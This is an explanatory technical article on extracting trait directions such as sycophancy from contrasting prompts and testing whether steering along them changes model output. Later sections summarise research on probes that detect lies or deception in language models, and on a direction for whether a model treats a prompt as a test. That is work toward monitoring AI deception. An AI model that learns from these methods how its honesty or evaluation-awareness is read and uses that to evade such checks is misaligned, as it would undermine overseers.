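# Extracting trait directions from contrasting prompts, and testing whether they change what a language model writes

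## Background: reading a direction and adding a direction

A trait direction is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), inside a language model. To find one, they run the model on contrasting scenarios, which are two matched sets of prompts, one that evokes the trait and one that does not, and compare the model's internal numbers on the two sets. They can then use the direction to measure how strongly a text shows the trait, or add it to the model's internal numbers during writing to try to steer the model toward more or less of the trait. A direction can measure a trait very well and still have little or no effect when added. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that steering methods nevertheless often reuse a direction that was found by looking for one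 that measures the trait well.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write each token, it takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. It computes these probabilities using a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 32 layers.

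At each token position, the model keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a stored vector for the token. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. The layer's attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The vector after layer 14, for example, is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that point. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

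An activation, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Because layers add to the stream, anything a researcher adds at layer 14 reaches all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This lets researchers intervene partway through a model's computation.

### One vector, two uses

A direction v is a vector with as many numbers as h. To compare the two, one takes their dot product: multiply them entry by entry and sum the results. With three numbers in place of several thousand, let h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Then

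v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

A different activation, (1, 4, −1), scores −0.2. The score measures only how far an activation extends along v, so changing the middle number of h from −1 to 50 leaves its score at 3.6.

Reading a direction means computing this score. A probe is a linear classifier that computes v·h and outputs "trait" when the score exceeds some threshold.

Steering means replacing h with h + c·v during generation, where c is the steering coefficient. With c = 5, the activation above becomes (5, −1, 7), and the remaining layers use the altered vector. A negative c shifts the activation in the opposite direction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told a Llama 2 model that people should eat only dessert and asked what it thought. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and a coefficient of 2,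 the model called this a great idea. With a coefficient of −2, it declined to recommend the diet. The steering effect is the change in a stated measure of behaviour, here the degree of flattery, relative to the same model without steering.

In the three-number example, steering also raised the score from 3.6 to 8.6. That increase provides no evidence, because adding 5 times any vector of length 1 raises the score along that vector by exactly 5. A random v would have produced the same increase. The evidence has to come from the text the model then writes.

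A good reading result shows that the model's activations on the two kinds of text differ along v. Steering tests a separate claim, that the later layers produce different text when we change the activations along v. Until someone has run that test, v is only a candidate direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes how a vector can work well for reading but have unintended effects when added. Suppose the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then pick up maleness along with French, which would help it sort that collection. Adding the same vector to get French output would also push the model towards writing about men.

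### Scoring a reading

Separation is how well the scores along a direction tell the two sets of scenarios apart, and researchers report it in three ways.

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold. It depends on the threshold and on the proportion of examples that have the trait. If nine texts in ten lack the trait, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 90 per cent of the time.

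AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random trait example scores higher than a random non-trait example. Suppose three trait examples score 3, 5 and 8, and three non-trait examples score 1, 2 and 4. The trait example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

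D-prime is the gap between the two class averages along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the averages are 2 and 8 and the standard deviation within each class is 3, d-prime is 2.

When the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, d-prime fixes the AUROC. Draw one score at random from each class and subtract. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference has an average of d-prime, and its own standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference comes out positive:

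AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same assumptions, with classes of equal size, give the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the averages, which is Φ(d-prime / 2).

| d-prime | AUROC | Accuracy at the halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

Above a d-prime of about 4, AUROC is so close to its maximum of 1 that it can barely increase, while d-prime can keep growing. Sadeghi and Becker therefore convert to d-prime when they compare probes whose AUROC is already near 1. A researcher can compute all three figures from stored activations, without altering anything inside the model.

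### The linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that one vector will work for both reading and adding rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode many high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or in the past tense, roughly as directions. This idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, and to the observation that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that if the strength of a concept is how far an activation extends along the concept's direction, then one can measure that extent to detect the concept and add to it to manipulate the concept.

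Park and colleagues found three distinct ideas under the one name. In the first, all matched word pairs for a concept share a direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that these ideas connect, but in their account the vector for measuring a concept and the vector for changing it are different objects, and converting one to the other requires multiplying by a particular matrix. Under the ordinary dot product, the two vectors need not point the same way. The proofs also cover only the final layer, where activations turn directly into word probabilities. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because experimenters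 have mostly found the clearest separation and the strongest steering in the middle layers.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. Lee and colleagues note that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. The weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for some concepts is true but tells us little, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one precisely defined feature and one set of data. They also propose that each author state whether they are claiming that a linear probe can decode the feature or that the model uses it to produce its output.

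Whether researchers find a direction for a feature can depend on how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99 per cent. Similarly, we can't tell from the general hypothesis whether a given model encodes a particular definition of sycophancy as a direction at a given layer.

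### From probes to persona vectors

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probes back to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision models in 2016. Researchers commonly took a good score to mean that the model had learned the property, and sometimes to show how the model worked. Belinkov objected that the probe and the model are trained separately. The probe's score indicates what one can extract from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Early work had largely assumed that the model does use it.

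In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that a probe can find in its activations. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a linear probe, removed every direction they could find that let a linear probe predict the property, and checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2 per cent compared with 94.0 before. Probe accuracy was similar for fine-grained parts of speech, at 89.5 per cent, but removing that information cut word prediction from 94 per cent to 12. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56 per cent, so part of the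 drop came from removing that many directions, regardless of what they encoded. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries in earlier layers and not used them after that. The results show that a probe can predict a property accurately from activations even when the model makes no measurable use of the property at that point. They don't test steering, which adds a direction instead of removing one.

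Adding vectors became a separate method in 2023, when Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition. It subtracts the activations of one prompt in a single pair from those of the other, then adds the difference at the start of a new prompt. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "love" and "hate" as an example of such a pair. Panickssery and colleagues considered the technique unreliable across behaviours and prompts, and noted that Turner and colleagues had tried it only on GPT-2-XL, by then an old model. Their version, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

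They reported that it worked for all seven behaviours they tried, but their figures are less uniform. In multiple-choice tests of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. A year later, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 40 datasets and measured its effect on individual inputs, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. On several datasets, it had the opposite of the intended effect for nearly half of the inputs.

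In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Persona vectors*, which automated the extraction of directions for personality traits. Lambert (2026) describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researcher supplies a trait's name and a short description. A strong language model writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, and the model under study answers questions under both. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations in the two conditions. Researchers use the same vector for steering and for reading, where it predicts how strongly the trait will show in an answer before the model starts writing it. The procedure can produce a candidate direction for any trait that can be described in a sentence, but finding out how that direction affects the model's writing takes a separate experiment.

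Several studies from 2026 tested reading and steering in the same models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions and found that the one that read a concept best was not the one that steered it best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reached a similar result for directions that track which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes the gap between reading and steering as documented in multiple domains. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), however, directions that separate English from Chinese or Spanish also switched the language in which two small models wrote. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which vectors made a model perform a task although the model's output layer, applied to the residual stream, did not reveal that task. A trained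 probe might have found what the output layer missed, so this is weaker evidence about reading in general than the title implies.

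## Extracting candidate directions from contrasting scenarios

To extract a direction, a researcher defines the trait in words, writes contrasting scenarios, runs the model on them, discards responses that do not fit their set, records the activations and computes one direction for each layer. The open-source toolkit *traitinterp*, by the developer ewernn, automates these steps. Each trait has a folder containing scenarios that elicit the trait, matched scenarios that do not, a definition with a scoring rubric, and questions for testing the finished direction by steering. The folder does not depend on a particular model, so a researcher can write it once and use it on Llama, Gemma or Qwen. The toolkit comes with six traits, including sycophancy.

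### Defining the trait

A definition can be as short as Lambert's example for sycophancy, "excessive agreeableness and flattery." That covers false praise for a bad poem, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or one that echoes the user's politics. The definition guides both the writing of the scenarios and the scoring of the responses, so a gap in it affects both. Scenarios about poems will give a direction for praise, which may not also cover giving in to objections.

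Fixing the facts of each scenario in advance can make a definition more precise. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) did this for honesty. Each scenario gave the model a role and a specific failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. A separate note recorded what an honest answer had to disclose, so leaving it out counted as dishonesty. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to record the correct answer to each question, so that a judge could distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one.

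The researcher must also decide whether the other set of scenarios should show the absence of the trait or its opposite. For sycophancy, the absence is ordinary polite accuracy, and the opposite might be harsh contradiction. The direction will run from what this set shows to what the trait set shows. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses opposites. Its example for empathy pairs an instruction to respond compassionately with one to be detached and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. The resulting direction therefore runs from coldness to empathy, and a neutral answer presumably falls in between.

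Opposite traits need not give exactly opposite directions. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted a separate vector for each end of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lambert gives a cosine similarity of −0.843 for outgoing and solitary, which means the outgoing vector is about 32 degrees from the exact opposite of the solitary vector.

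### Four scenario formats

Researchers write contrasting scenarios in several formats, which differ in how much they keep the same between the two sets. In the examples below, a system prompt is an instruction the model receives before the conversation begins.

| Format | Trait scenario | Matched scenario | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed system prompts | "Please the user above all", then "Is my business plan ready for investors?" | "Be accurate, even if you must disagree", then the same question | The question |
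| Matched sentences | "Yes, you are right that 7 × 8 is 54." | "No, you are wrong that 7 × 8 is 54." | Topic, length and sentence structure |
| Multiple choice | A user's claim that 7 × 8 is 54, with the options (A) agree and (B) disagree, ending in "(A)" | The same text, ending in "(B)" | Everything except the answer letter |
| Unfinished text | "Ana badly wanted the job. The owner asked about his dreadful novel, and she said" | "Ana did not want the job. The owner asked about his dreadful novel, and she said" | The situation and the closing words |

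Opposed system prompts work for any trait that a researcher can put into an instruction, and the model writes its own responses. But the two responses may have little in common apart from the question. One may be longer, more cheerful or less detailed, and the direction can reflect these differences as well as the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes this problem for contrast sets in general. Herbster and colleagues reduced the differences between the prompts by making the honest and dishonest versions identical except for a closing instruction.

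With matched sentences, the researcher controls every word and the model doesn't have to write anything. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes representation engineering, a method from 2023, as using pairs that differ only in the target concept. The drawback is that the model only reads the flattery. Its activations could be different when it writes flattery, and those are the activations that matter for steering.

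Multiple-choice questions keep the most text the same between the two samples in a pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes making one sample by appending the answer letter that matches the behaviour to a question, and the second by appending the other letter. If the sycophantic answer were always (A), the direction would also include the difference between the tokens "A" and "B". Swapping the options in half of the items removes this. If the trait contributes a vector s to each difference and the letters contribute l, with its sign flipped when the options are swapped, then half of the differences are s + l, half are s − l, and their average is s.

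Unfinished texts suit a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. ewernn's toolkit accepts a plain list of such texts without system prompts, so the trait has to come from the story. In the example above, the model continues with whatever Ana would say. The direction would therefore describe a character's flattery, which may or may not match the flattery of a chatbot built from the same model.

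Another method is to sort scenarios by what the model does instead of writing a contrast. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this with a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward and more risk. They gave the model many boards and split them by how many cards it predicted it would turn over. For sycophancy, one could present many false claims, each as a user's opinion, and separate the claims the model accepts from those it corrects. Both sets would then have the same instructions but different claims, and the accepted claims might simply be harder to recognise as false.

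### The automated persona-vector pipeline

The persona-vector method of August 2025 has a language model write opposed system prompts. ewernn adapted the core of traitinterp's extraction code from it, and other researchers have reused the method with small changes. Karny and colleagues ran a version on sycophancy and 15 other traits. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions designed to bring out the trait or its opposite. One empathy question asked how the model would support a close friend who had just lost their job. The model under study, Llama 3.2 3B, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 responses per trait.

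Feng and colleagues also used five pairs and 40 questions, but set aside half the questions for testing the finished vector. The same language model generated their prompts, questions and scoring rubric, so all three depended on how that model interprets the trait.

Steering vectors work less well when a weaker model writes the contrasting prompts, though perhaps not by much. Feng and colleagues had different models write the prompts, then used the resulting vectors to steer Llama 3 8B on a personality benchmark. The mean score was 9.60 with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.93 with prompts from a Qwen model of about one billion parameters. A simple prompt telling Llama to show the personality, without steering, scored 8.39. The comparison covers only one target model and one benchmark.

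### Vetting the responses

A model does not always follow its system prompt. For example, it may open with praise even when told to be blunt. The pipelines therefore pass each response to a judge, a second language model that scores how strongly the response shows the trait.

Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each response from 0 to 100. They kept responses to trait prompts that scored above 50 and responses to opposing prompts that scored below 50. They chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the prompts, to reduce the risk of shared mistakes. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50, which removes garbled text that sounds flattering.

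Some simple algebra shows what happens without vetting. Let μ₊ be the average activation for responses that show the trait and μ₋ the average for those that do not. Suppose a share p of the responses in the trait set fail to show the trait, a share q of those in the other set show it by mistake, and these misplaced responses otherwise resemble the set they belong in. The difference between the two averages is then

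((1 − p)μ₊ + pμ₋) − ((1 − q)μ₋ + qμ₊) = (1 − p − q)(μ₊ − μ₋).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the vector is 70 per cent as long as it should be, but its direction is unchanged. Misplaced responses do more harm when they belong to neither group. If a fifth of the trait prompts produce refusals, whose average activation is r, the result is 0.8(μ₊ − μ₋) + 0.2(r − μ₋), so the "sycophancy" vector partly represents refusal.

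Vetting can also create an imbalance between the sets. If the model flatters people about their poems but won't endorse false arithmetic, vetting will remove the arithmetic responses from the trait set but not from the opposing set. The direction will then partly reflect the difference between poetry and arithmetic. Dropping both responses to a question whenever either one fails keeps the topics matched, but discards more data. The threshold of 50 is also lenient, since it keeps a trait response that scores 51 and an opposing one that scores 49, even though their scores are nearly equal.

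Matched sentences and multiple-choice items don't require the model to generate responses, so there are none to vet. The accuracy of their labels depends on how well the author judged which sentence or option is sycophantic.

### Where to record the activations

The researcher next runs each prompt and response through the model and stores the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each layer. For 400 responses of 200 tokens each, this is about 10.5 billion numbers, or 21 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping one vector per layer for each response reduces this to about 105 megabytes. The method used to reduce a response's 200 vectors at each layer to one affects what the direction captures.

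Researchers often take activations from the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt but has not started its response. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the mean difference at this position as the de facto standard, and used this position for six of the nine extraction methods they compared. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually part of the fixed formatting that comes before every response. The token is therefore the same in both scenarios, and any difference in its activation must have come from earlier positions through the attention blocks. That difference could reflect how the model is about to respond, or only that the prompt contained "please" rather than "accurate", which might not affect the response.

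For multiple-choice items, Tan and colleagues followed the original method of contrastive activation addition and recorded activations at the answer letter. An earlier position would not work because these models process text from left to right, so two texts that are identical up to the letter have identical activations before it, and their difference is zero. At the letter, the activation contains the vector for the token "A" or "B" and whatever the layers have added by connecting that letter to its option's text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) instead records activations just before the answer, which requires the two prompts themselves to differ.

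It is easy to record at the wrong token. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the researchers wanted a direction for whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as real use. Recording at a fixed position often captured padding (filler that makes texts the same length) or the end-of-text token, so they moved to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter and adjusted the position for each model. Comparing models makes this problem worse, because different models split the same text into different tokens. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore defines the position by its role in the text, as the place that carries the answer, and uses the same role for both members of a pair.

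The third option is to average the activations over every token of the response, as the persona-vector pipeline does. This captures what persists through the response, such as a consistently admiring tone, and averages out much of what is specific to individual words. It also dilutes brief differences, so if only ten of 100 tokens differ along the trait, the average shows a tenth of their difference. The average also includes the activations on the flattering words, so part of the direction may reflect only that the response contains "brilliant" and "wonderful".

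Researchers often extract a direction from one set of token positions and use it at others. Karny and colleagues extracted directions from activations averaged over responses, then scored new system prompts by the activation at their last token. Steering likewise changes activations at individual tokens, not averages. Two results give some evidence that directions carry over to other positions, though both tested reading activations, not steering. Herbster and colleagues fitted their direction to averages over responses and found that it still separated individual tokens from honest and dishonest responses. Panickssery and colleagues extracted a refusal vector at answer letters and used it to score the tokens of ordinary text. The phrase "I cannot help" scored positive, and a phrase about hacking into a friend's Instagram account scored negative.

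### How depth changes the result

The recordings cover every layer, so each formula gives one direction per layer, and the directions can differ greatly between layers. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, measured this for 20 emotions. A small model wrote ten stories for each emotion. Jeong recorded the activation at the midpoint of each story, averaged the ten activations and subtracted an average for neutral text, then calculated the average cosine similarity between the 20 resulting vectors. An average near 1 means that the vectors for different emotions, such as joy and fear, point in nearly the same direction.

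| Layer of SmolLM2-1.7B | Depth | Average cosine between emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 0.960 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.357 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.407 |
| 24 | 100% | 0.930 |

At layer 6, two emotion vectors were typically only about 16 degrees apart. Jeong's explanation is that the early layers mostly represent the tokens themselves and the last layers mostly represent the next token, so the emotion is clearest in the middle layers. A joy vector from layer 6 might well distinguish joyful stories from neutral text, but sad stories would probably score almost as high on it.

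Jeong calls this measure "separation", but unlike AUROC and d-prime, it compares vectors for different traits with one another. Jeong also describes the pattern as independent of the model's architecture, but the four values above come from one model, at four of its 24 layers. They are a good reason to include the middle layers in a search, but not enough to justify choosing layer 12 without one.

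The same study compared vectors from stories the model wrote with vectors from passages it only read. For SmolLM2, the average cosine was 0.357 for written stories and 0.665 for passages, and it was lower for written stories in all seven models that allowed the comparison. This fits the concern about matched sentences, that reading about a trait may activate it less distinctly than expressing it does. However, Jeong used ten stories per emotion but only three passages, and recorded the stories at the midpoint and the passages at the last token. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

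### Four formulas for a direction

At a given layer and position, the researcher now has n activations from trait scenarios, a₁ to aₙ, and n from the matched scenarios, b₁ to bₙ. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three pairs of two-entry activations are enough to show how the formulas work.

| Pair | Trait activation a | Matched activation b | Difference a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
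| 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 6) | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |

The mean difference is the average of the last column:

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = μ₊ − μ₋.

The three differences add up to (6, 3), and dividing by 3 gives v = (2, 1). Averaging each class first gives the same answer, since μ₊ = (4, 4) and μ₋ = (2, 3). The pairing therefore doesn't affect the result, and subtracting the class means also works when the two sets are unmatched or differ in size. Pairing matters when writing the scenarios, because it keeps the two sets alike in respects other than the trait.

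Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best single vector in one specific sense. If we add the same v to every matched activation, the average squared distance to its trait partner is smallest when v is the mean difference. The reason is that, for any v,

average of ‖aᵢ − bᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖aᵢ − bᵢ − (μ₊ − μ₋)‖² + ‖(μ₊ − μ₋) − v‖².

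The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second term is zero only when v = μ₊ − μ₋. In the example, adding (2, 1) moves the matched activations to (3, 4), (4, 4) and (5, 4). The activation at (4, 4) now equals its partner, and the other two are each 2 away from theirs. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it does not establish that the later layers will turn the shifted activation into sycophantic text.

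The other three formulas also use how the activations vary around their averages. Logistic regression fits a probe that estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a trait scenario:

P(trait | h) = σ(w·h + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the probe adjusts the vector w and the number c to give the correct labels high probabilities, and the direction is w divided by its length. Fitting usually starts from w = 0 and c = 0, where every example gets a probability of one half. At that point, each trait example adds its activation to the update of w with weight ½, and each matched example adds its activation with weight −½. The sum is (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋), so the first step goes exactly along the mean difference. After that, examples that the probe classifies confidently lose influence, and those near the boundary increasingly determine the direction.

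In the example, a straight line can separate the two classes completely. Logistic regression then has no finite best w, because making a separating w longer always raises the probabilities of the correct classes. As w grows, its direction approaches (2, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In practice, researchers penalize the length of w, which stops the growth and makes the final direction depend on the penalty's strength.

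The Fisher discriminant corrects the mean difference for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ here stands for the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries record how much each number varies among examples of the same class, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. In the example, the first number has a variance of 1 in both classes. The second has a variance of 4 among the trait activations and 0 among the matched ones, so the average is 2. The covariance between the two numbers is 2 in the trait class and 0 in the other, which averages to 1. This gives

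Σ = [1, 1; 1, 2] and Σ⁻¹ = [2, −1; −1, 1],

with a semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (2, 1) gives w = (3, −1).

The second entry is now negative, even though trait activations have a higher second number on average. Within a class, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the second cancels variation in the first that is unrelated to the trait. This direction has the highest d-prime of any direction on the data that produced it, at about 2.24 compared with 1.58 for the mean difference. It is a good choice for reading the trait, but steering along it with a positive coefficient would lower the second number, whereas moving from the matched average to the trait average would raise it.

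With real activations, Σ is hard to estimate. For vectors of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 400 responses isn't invertible. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry. The choice of constant also affects the direction, which moves towards the mean difference as the constant grows.

Representation engineering uses the first principal component of the pair differences. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the differences vary most around their own average:

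u = the unit vector that maximises Σ (u·(dᵢ − d̄))²,

where dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, d̄ is the average of the dᵢ, and Σ is again an ordinary sum. In the example, subtracting (2, 1) from the differences leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). All of the variation is in the second number, so u = (0, 1). Every pair differs by exactly 2 in the first number, which is the most consistent effect of the trait, and the principal component ignores it because it does not vary.

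Im and Li consider the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference would recover that vector, but the principal component would be undefined because the differences would not vary. They found a similar problem in Llama activations for corrigibility, where the two classes differed in a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component. Some implementations do not subtract the average before computing the principal component, which would give about (0.74, 0.68) in the example, much closer to the mean difference. A principal component also has no inherent sign, because u and −u capture the same variation, so the researcher has to check which one corresponds to the trait.

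| Formula | Direction in the example | AUROC on the six activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | approaches (2, −1) | 1.00 |
| Fisher discriminant | (3, −1) | 1.00 |
| First principal component of the differences | (0, 1) | 0.67 |

These scores use the same six activations that produced the directions, so they favour the formulas that fit the data most closely. The section on separation covers how much of such a score remains on held-out data.

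On real data, the formulas sometimes agree closely. Herbster and colleagues compared logistic regression with the mean difference at every layer of two models. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6 27B, so the choice of formula barely changed the direction. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Honest and dishonest responses overlapped more in Qwen, and they suggest that with more overlap, logistic regression rotates away from the line between the averages to classify more examples correctly.

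The formulas also give vectors of different lengths. The mean difference is as long as the distance between the two class averages, while a principal component has length 1. Herbster and colleagues rescaled their logistic-regression direction so that its length matched the gap between the class averages along that direction. Kocielnik and colleagues set all their vectors to length 1 and then scaled each by how much activations vary along it. Comparing methods at the same steering coefficient can therefore mean comparing different amounts of steering.

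### Counting the candidates

Every combination of layer, position and formula produces a candidate direction. *Persona Matters* computes vectors for the average over the prompt, the last prompt token and the average over the response. With those three positions, four formulas and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a single set of sycophancy scenarios gives

32 × 3 × 4 = 384 candidates.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, which raises the number to 960. Each additional set of scenarios adds another 960. Some methods also use individual components within each layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes inference-time intervention as training a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

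Many of these candidates are nearly the same, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and the formulas can produce directions as similar as those for compassion. Well under 384 of the directions are therefore distinct, but counting them would require comparing the candidates.

Some researchers avoid the search by fixing the choices in advance. Based on earlier results, *Persona Matters* uses the average over the response and a single layer about halfway through each model. Others, according to Lambert's account of persona vectors, test the candidates and pick the layer with the strongest steering effect. Computing all 384 candidates takes little extra work once the activations are saved, but testing them by steering is far slower because the model has to write new text each time. With 20 questions and five steering coefficients for each candidate, a full test would require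 a judge to score 38,400 responses.

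## What the extraction step assumes

All 384 candidates come from the same scenarios, and the formulas return a direction whatever those scenarios contain. For example, subtracting the average activation for texts about dogs from the average for texts about cats gives a vector. Treating one of the candidates as a direction for sycophancy requires six assumptions, any of which can be false without causing an error in the calculation.

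### The scenarios produce the trait itself

The first assumption is that the trait scenarios make the model show the trait. The scenarios may only describe the trait or ask for it, in which case a direction extracted for flattery, for example, might reflect the request for flattery rather than flattery itself.

Some honesty probes have this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) traces one such design to the 2023 work on representation engineering. The design places the same true scientific statements after two instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful. Because the statements are true, neither set contains a lie. The sets differ in the instruction and in whether the statements obey it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the design almost unchanged in 2025 to train a deception probe.

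Von Klinski and colleagues tested the 2025 probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth, and asked each one roughly 100 factual questions. They collected true answers to the same questions under an ordinary assistant prompt. The probe ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have reached that score just by distinguishing the prompts. When they placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The true answers were now out of character, which may have contributed to the fall.

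The same study shows that it matters whether the model reads a statement as plain text or as its own answer. A probe trained on bare true and false statements reached an AUROC of only 0.628 on the persona answers, with each answer kept under its original prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues presented the same training statements as the assistant's replies to a request for a fact, the AUROC rose to 0.899. They also moved the recording point from the statement's last token to the marker that ends the assistant's turn, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

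Even when a lie appears as the assistant's reply, the model may not have written it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, point out that a model's activations may differ depending on whether it reproduces an existing lie or produces its own. They had the model under study write both a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt, and used a second model to check them. This gave a usable pair for about 90 per cent of the prompts, so it is often practical to replace prewritten answers with the model's own.

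Vetting the responses shows whether the model produced the trait. A researcher can check the direction itself by scoring texts that discuss sycophancy without showing it, such as a dictionary definition or a blunt review that accuses someone of flattery. If these score as high as real flattery, the direction reflects the topic more than the behaviour.

### On average, only the trait differs

The second assumption is that differences between the two sets of prompts average out, except for the trait. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extracted a formality direction from 50 pairs of prompts. Their example of a formal prompt is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance," and their informal example is "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts also differ in medium and audience.

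| Feature | Formal prompt | Informal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | Text message |
| Reader | Unstated, probably a colleague or manager | A friend |
| Task | Summarise | Tell someone how it went |
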